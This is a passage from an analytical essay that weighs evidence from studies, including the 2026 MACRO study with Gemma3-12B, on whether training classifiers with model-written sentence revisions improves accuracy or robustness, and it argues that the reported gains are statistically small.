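The fall is weak evidence of harm, though. Every score on this test is an even number, which suggests that the test had only 50 examples. If so, the largest drop would be six examples, and each score would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The original model also scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing, so it had little robustness to lose. For two of the three sources of revisions, the researchers also used different training settings from the baseline. The third, which used the same settings, raised the ordinary score by 3.0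 points and lowered the score on human revisions by 4 points, which would be two examples.

Many of the machine-written revisions were probably mislabelled. Only 43% to 51% of the English XNLI revisions changed the prediction of the classifier under study. An unchanged prediction doesn't prove that the correct label stayed the same, but Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also found that the models writing the revisions sometimes copied the original or added a "not" that left the label unchanged.

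In the other 2026 study, *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues used a much more recent classifier. They fine-tuned Gemma3-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, to sort sentences by topic in seven languages. The sentences came from SIB200, which has seven topics such as sport and health, and TAXI1500, which consists of Bible verses. They trained the model on the original sentences, either alone or with revisions that Gemma itself had written, and kept only revisions that the model assigned the intended label.

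| Training data | SIB200 | TAXI1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals alone | 92.5 | 76.9 |
| With revisions from simple prompting | 91.8 | 75.2 |
| With revisions from a model trained on good examples | 93.0 | 76.6 |
| With revisions from a model trained on good and bad examples | 93.1 | 77.2 |

The prompting method comes from *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, and its revisions lowered accuracy on both datasets. *MACRO* introduces the method in the last row, which trains Gemma to favor revisions that change its own prediction with few edits. Only this method's revisions raised accuracy on both datasets.

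The gains are very small. Individual scores on TAXI1500 differ by multiples of 0.9 points, which implies about 111 verses per language, or 777 answers across the seven languages. The 0.4-point gain is therefore about three more correct answers, and the 1.7-point loss is about thirteen fewer. The seven languages are also not independent tests, because they use translations of the same verses. The study provides some evidence that poor revisions can lower a modern model's accuracy, but almost none that good revisions raise it.

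These comparisons are also additive, and they don't test out-of-domain generalization because the test sentences come from the same datasets as the training sentences. A more direct experiment would use the human revisions from 2019 to compare Gemma trained on 8,330 augmented SNLI pairs with Gemma trained on 8,330 ordinary ones, testing both on MNLI. SNLI and MNLI may be in the pretraining data of recent language models, so the experiment would also need sentence pairs written after the model's training data ends.
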